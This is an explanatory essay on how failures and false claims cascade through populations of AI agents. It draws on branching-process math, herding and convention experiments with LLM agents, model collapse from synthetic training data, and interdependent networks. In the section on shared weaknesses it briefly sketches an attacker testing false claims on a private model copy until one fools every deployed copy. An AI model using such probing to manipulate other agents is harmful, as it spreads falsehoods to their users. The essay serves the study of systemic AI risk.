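A population of AI systems fits the definition of a complex adaptive system more easily than a single trained model does. A single model is a doubtful example because its parameters adjust to one another during training but usually stay fixed after release, however many people use it. An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out tasks such as searching the web, writing code or posting messages. When agents read one another's output and change what they do in response, the parts of the system are adjusting to one another, even if no model's parameters change. Similarly, the drivers on the ring road formed a jam by reacting to one another, without learning anything new about driving.

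A population of AI systems can meet the definition of a complex adaptive system and still be harmless, because feedback may damp a disturbance instead of amplifying it. The danger of a cascade depends mainly on how many more events each one causes.

### When one event triggers another

Suppose that an agent picks up a false claim and repeats it to 20 others, and that each of these has a 4 per cent chance of accepting the claim and repeating it to 20 more. Each event then triggers R = 20 × 0.04 = 0.8 others on average. Counting the first event, the expected total is

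1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

or five events when R is 0.8. If the chance of acceptance rises from 4 to 6 per cent, R becomes 1.2 and the sum has no limit. The cascade can then continue until it runs out of agents to reach. The last column of the table assumes that the number of events each one triggers varies at random, following a Poisson distribution.

| Average number of events each one triggers (R) | Expected total | Chance that the cascade runs away |
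|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0% |
| 1.05 | no limit | 9% |
| 1.2 | no limit | 31% |
| 2 | no limit | 80% |

When R is below 1, every cascade dies out, though its expected size rises quickly as R approaches 1. When R is above 1, many cascades still die out early by chance. At an R of 1.2, the chance that three incidents in a row all die out is about one in three, so a short run of harmless incidents is weak evidence that a system is safe.

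### Herding among copies of a model

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, October 2026) measured how strongly AI agents follow one another. The study adapted Music Lab, an experiment in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs, and some of the people could see how many times others had downloaded each song. The new version used 48 computer-generated songs and 13 models. Each agent saw the titles, picked four, read the lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend.

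For each model, the researchers ran 17 separate "worlds". In one, 1,440 agents chose independently. In eight weak-influence worlds, each with 720 agents, agents could see how many recommendations each song had so far. Eight strong-influence worlds also listed the most recommended songs first. The experiment used 168,480 agents in all.

The researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare each song's share of the recommendations with its share in the independent world. The average divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Divergence grows faster than the shift in shares, so a ninefold divergence does not mean that the shares moved nine times as far. If two songs would each get half the recommendations from independent agents, a shift to 60 and 40 per cent gives a divergence of 0.02. A shift to about 79 and 21 per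 cent gives a divergence nine times as large, but the leading song's gain is only about three times as large, at 29 points instead of 10.

Early choices had lasting effects. For all 13 models under strong influence, the preferences of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than the song's independent appeal did. People also favored songs that led early, but in 15 of the 16 human worlds, popularity moved closer to independent appeal in the second half of the experiment. Among the AI agents, the average change under strong influence was close to zero, though a longer experiment might have shown some correction.

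The comparison with people is rough because the human participants listened to real bands, sampled as many songs as they liked and downloaded songs instead of recommending them. The agents could sample only four songs, and their divergence fell when the researchers let them sample 12.

Comparisons between models are more reliable, because every model had the same task. More capable models generally herded less. The rank correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and its divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the second result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). GPT-5 came close to the human figure under strong influence. Hashemi and colleagues expect newer models to be less susceptible to influence on simple tasks like this one, but warn that harder tasks, direct messages between agents and rewards for agreeing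 could make them more susceptible.

### Tipping a convention

Agents can also settle on a shared habit that nobody chose for them. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli repeatedly paired agents at random from a population of 24. Each agent in a pair picked one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if the two picks matched and losing 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered only its last five rounds, and its instructions did not mention a wider population. With all four models tested, the whole population came to use a single letter.

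The populations also had preferences that did not show up in tests of individual agents. In a version with only the letters Q and M, agents based on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 per cent of the time on their first turn, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By the third turn the figure was 56 per cent, because the agents responded differently to histories that were identical except that Q and M were swapped. Further interactions reinforced this preference for M.

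The researchers then added agents that always used the letter the population had rejected. The share of such agents needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2 per cent with one model to 67 per cent with another. In a comparable experiment with people, the threshold was 25 per cent.

The 2 per cent figure is one agent in a population of 48, in a version where agents remembered only three rounds. It also reflects the model's own preference, since it takes fewer committed agents to establish a letter that the population already favours. One Llama 3.1 population abandoned its less favoured letter without any committed agents. The result shows that a very small minority can sometimes change a convention, but the choice between two letters is arbitrary. An agent that refuses to run malicious code has reasons besides its neighbours' behaviour, so its refusal may be harder to overturn.

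### Predicting a cascade from individual agents

By Simon's definition, the behaviour of a complex system is hard to infer from its parts. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, November 2026) tests how hard that inference is for information cascades. In the study, 1,000 agents, all running the same small model, decided whether to share a political post. Each agent's prompt included the number of accounts it followed and how many of them had shared the post. An agent that declined got another chance whenever more of the accounts it followed shared the post.

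The cascades had clear tipping points. In a network with a few very well-connected agents, a post reached at least half the population if about 6 to 15 per cent of agents shared it at the start, depending on the post.

Baumann and Starnini questioned single agents to predict these results. They asked 200 times for each combination of the number of contacts and the number who had shared. They then put the measured probabilities into a standard theory of cascades on networks. The predictions closely matched the full simulations, including the tipping points.

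The match is less surprising because the agents had no memory and responded only to the post and the two numbers in the prompt. But the predictions worked only when the measurements reflected each agent's situation. When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared a post, it shared at most 1 per cent of the time. When 20 of 100 had, which is the same proportion, it shared between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post. A forecast that used one average response for all agents could miss a cascade entirely, as it did when a post about gun rights spread from 1.6 per cent of agents to 73 per cent on a sparse network.

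Small errors in the measured response matter most near the tipping point, for the same reason that the totals in the first table grow as R approaches 1. The chain doubles the effect of a small error if each extra sharer leads to 0.5 more sharers, and multiplies it by 20 if each leads to 0.95 more.

A population of agents can therefore be complex and still predictable. Predicting a real population would be much harder, because its agents would differ in their models, instructions and memories, and every difference that affects their behaviour would need measuring.

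### Cascades in teams of agents

*Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (Venkatesh and Cui, April 2026) covers more than 1.5 million interactions among agents working in teams of 8 to 512 on programming, planning, reasoning and question-answering. Venkatesh and Cui defined a cascade as all the activity that followed from an initial claim, such as delegating part of a task, revising or contradicting an answer, or merging several results.

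Most cascades were small and a few were very large. The sizes fitted a truncated power law, in which the probability of size x is

P(X = x) ∝ x^(−α) × e^(−x/c)

The first factor is an ordinary power law. The second makes sizes far above the cutoff c extremely rare. Overall, the density exponent α was between 2 and 3 for every type of activity, though it ranged from 1.82 to 3.07 across individual tasks and team structures. For total activity in a cascade, α was 2.22, which corresponds to a tail exponent of 1.22.

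A pure power law with that exponent would have infinite variance, but the cutoff makes it finite. The cutoff also makes it unsafe to extrapolate from the power law. For delegation chains in planning tasks in one type of network, α was 1.94 and the cutoff was 61. Under the power law alone, a chain of 610 steps would be 87 times less likely than one of 61. With the cutoff, it is about 700,000 times less likely.

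Venkatesh and Cui attribute the cutoff to practical limits, including the number of agents, the length of text a model can handle and the computing budget. These limits can change. The largest cascades grew roughly as the number of agents to the power 0.85, so a team 64 times as large would have a largest cascade about 34 times as large. Part of this growth may have occurred because the researchers gave larger teams more work.

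They also suggest that the teams operate near the critical point, where each claim leads to about one more. The exponents don't establish this, because the simplest branching process has a density exponent of 1.5 at R = 1, well below 2.22. But agents tend to return to claims that are already busy, which could change the exponent.

These sizes measure activity rather than harm. A hard problem may require a cascade of 1,000 steps, and a single wrong step could do more damage than all 1,000. But very intense activity tended to accompany failure, and 68 per cent of the runs in the most intense group failed. The agents in those runs kept opening new lines of work and contradicting one another without combining the results. Prompting agents to merge their work when this imbalance grew too large improved their success rate.

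### Training on AI-generated text

AI systems also influence one another when one model's output becomes part of the next model's training data. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a 125-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a replacement dataset, trained the next model on that, and continued for several generations. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real text, and later generations were 20 to 28 points worse. The researchers call this decline model collapse.

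*RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates one cause with a die. In ten rolls of a fair die, there is a 16 per cent chance of never rolling a 2, and a 73 per cent chance that at least one of the six numbers will be missing. A new die made to match those ten rolls would give any missing number a probability of zero, so it could never come back. In the same way, rare words and facts drop out of generated text first, and later models can't recover them from that text.

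Shumailov and colleagues found that performance fell only slightly when they kept a random 10 per cent of the original data in each round of training. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, kept all the data, adding each generation's output to the real data instead of replacing it. The loss of their small language models stayed level or fell.

They also worked out why in a simple linear model. Each generation adds the same amount of error if it replaces the data, but if the data accumulate, generation i adds at most 1/i² as much as the first, so the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the original error. The table also includes a third case, in which the dataset grows but contains only the latest model's output.

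| Generations | Error if data are replaced | Upper limit if data accumulate | Approximate error if the dataset grows but is all synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.6 | 5.2 |

More data slows the decline, but in this model only the original data stops it.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that collapse persists in mixtures of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. This seems to contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, but the two papers define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count only error that keeps growing from one generation to the next, whereas *Strong Model Collapse* compares training on a mixture with training on the same amount of purely real data. Error can stop growing and still be higher than it would have been with real data alone. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues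 (2025) found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. They argue that the worst predictions depend on developers throwing away their real data, which is unlikely, but that the loss of rare material is a real threat. Even when Gerstgrasser and colleagues let data accumulate, their image models showed a sign of this loss. The models still produced varied faces but stopped generating details such as glasses.

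Models often learn from other companies' models as well as their own. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network and prove, for several standard statistical models, that collapse depends on the pattern of connections. A model can learn entirely from other models without collapsing if each of its sources can be traced back to natural data or another stable source. One unstable source can be enough to make it collapse. In one example, a model that learns from both a stable source and a model trained only on its own output collapses along with the second.

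Since then, developers have used generated text productively. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models and found that a mixture of one-third rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text could reach the same loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. Model-written textbooks were less useful. Models trained only on them had a notably higher loss, and some mixtures showed patterns that theories of collapse predict. The study covered only one round of training, so it can't show what happens over many generations.

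Companies now train models on very large amounts of AI-generated text. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 400-billion-parameter model for which a data company generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text and code. Most of this material was rephrased from selected web documents, so it still drew on outside sources. The model performed well, which is good evidence that large amounts of generated text do not inevitably ruin a model.

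This feedback loop is also slower than a cascade among agents because each round requires a new training run. The developer can test the model and change the data between rounds, but tests of average performance may miss the gradual loss of rare knowledge.

### Networks that depend on each other

Failures can spread much faster when two networks need each other to function. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009), Buldyrev and colleagues modelled such a pair. Each node depends on a partner in the other network, as a power station might depend on the server that controls it. A node works only if it and its partner are each connected to the main cluster of their own network. Failures can therefore pass back and forth between the two networks.

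Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial damage, k the average number of links per node and W the share still working at the end. For links placed at random,

single network: W = p(1 − e^(−kW))

two interdependent networks: W = p(1 − e^(−kW))²

The bracket appears twice in the second formula because a node needs both clusters. The results below are for an average of four links per node.

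| Nodes removed at the start | Still working in a single network | Still working in each interdependent network |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually and keeps a main cluster until three-quarters of its nodes are gone. The interdependent pair looks only slightly weaker at first, then collapses completely when the initial damage reaches about 39 per cent. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) describes this as the main difference between isolated and interdependent systems. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that a network in which some nodes have far more links than others copes better with random failures on its own, but worse when it depends on another network.

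AI could create such a pair if data centres need electricity from a grid whose operators rely on AI running in those data centres. The abrupt collapse in the model depends on a node always failing when its partner fails. Backup generators and manual controls weaken that coupling. Kolt and colleagues warn about AI in critical infrastructure but do not measure how tightly the systems are coupled, so it is unclear whether the model applies to those systems.

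### Shared weaknesses

Many AI products can fail together because they use the same model, even if none of them affects the others. Suppose 1,000 products each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure this year. The expected number of failures is ten, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, the actual number will probably be close to ten, and the chance of more than 30 is tiny. If the only possible cause is a defect in a shared model that would make every product fail, there is a 99 per cent chance that none will fail and a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 will.

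Shared weaknesses also make AI systems less useful as checks on one another. If three models each make a mistake 5 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong only 0.7 per cent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the same as a single model.

A shared weakness can also turn a small cascade into a large one. In the example of the false claim, each listener had a 4 per cent chance of accepting it. If the listeners use different models with unrelated weaknesses, a claim that fools one listener still has a 4 per cent chance of fooling each of the others, and R is 0.8. If they all use copies of one model, and 1 claim in 25 fools every copy while the rest fool none, the average chance is still 4 per cent, but R is 20 for a claim that works. An attacker could test claims on a private copy of the model until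 one worked.

Real models are between these extremes. In Baumann and Starnini's experiment, when one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it 82 per cent of the time if it was the gun-rights post and at most 23 per cent if it was any other post. An average over many messages can therefore hide the few that would spread.

### Cascades outside the laboratory

There appear to be few well-documented cascades of failure among deployed AI systems. The experiments with songs, letters and political posts were all simulations, and Kolt and colleagues give no real case of one AI system's failure setting off a chain of others. Baumann and Starnini mention cybersecurity incidents caused by swarms of AI agents but do not trace how one agent's actions led to another's. The CrowdStrike outage was mainly a shared fault, since the same update disabled each computer directly.

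The shortage of documented cascades may reflect gaps in the records more than the rarity of cascades. Investigators may need logs from several companies to establish that one failure caused another, whereas a news report can describe the harm without them. Real feedback loops are easier to find because developers openly train models on other models' output. So far, the best-documented results of this training are mostly beneficial.

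With better records, investigators could estimate R directly. If they traced 100 incidents and found that earlier incidents in the same group had triggered 45 of them, each incident would have triggered 0.45 others on average. That estimate would apply only to the systems and connections in the records, and R could rise as companies let agents exchange more messages and act on them without human approval.
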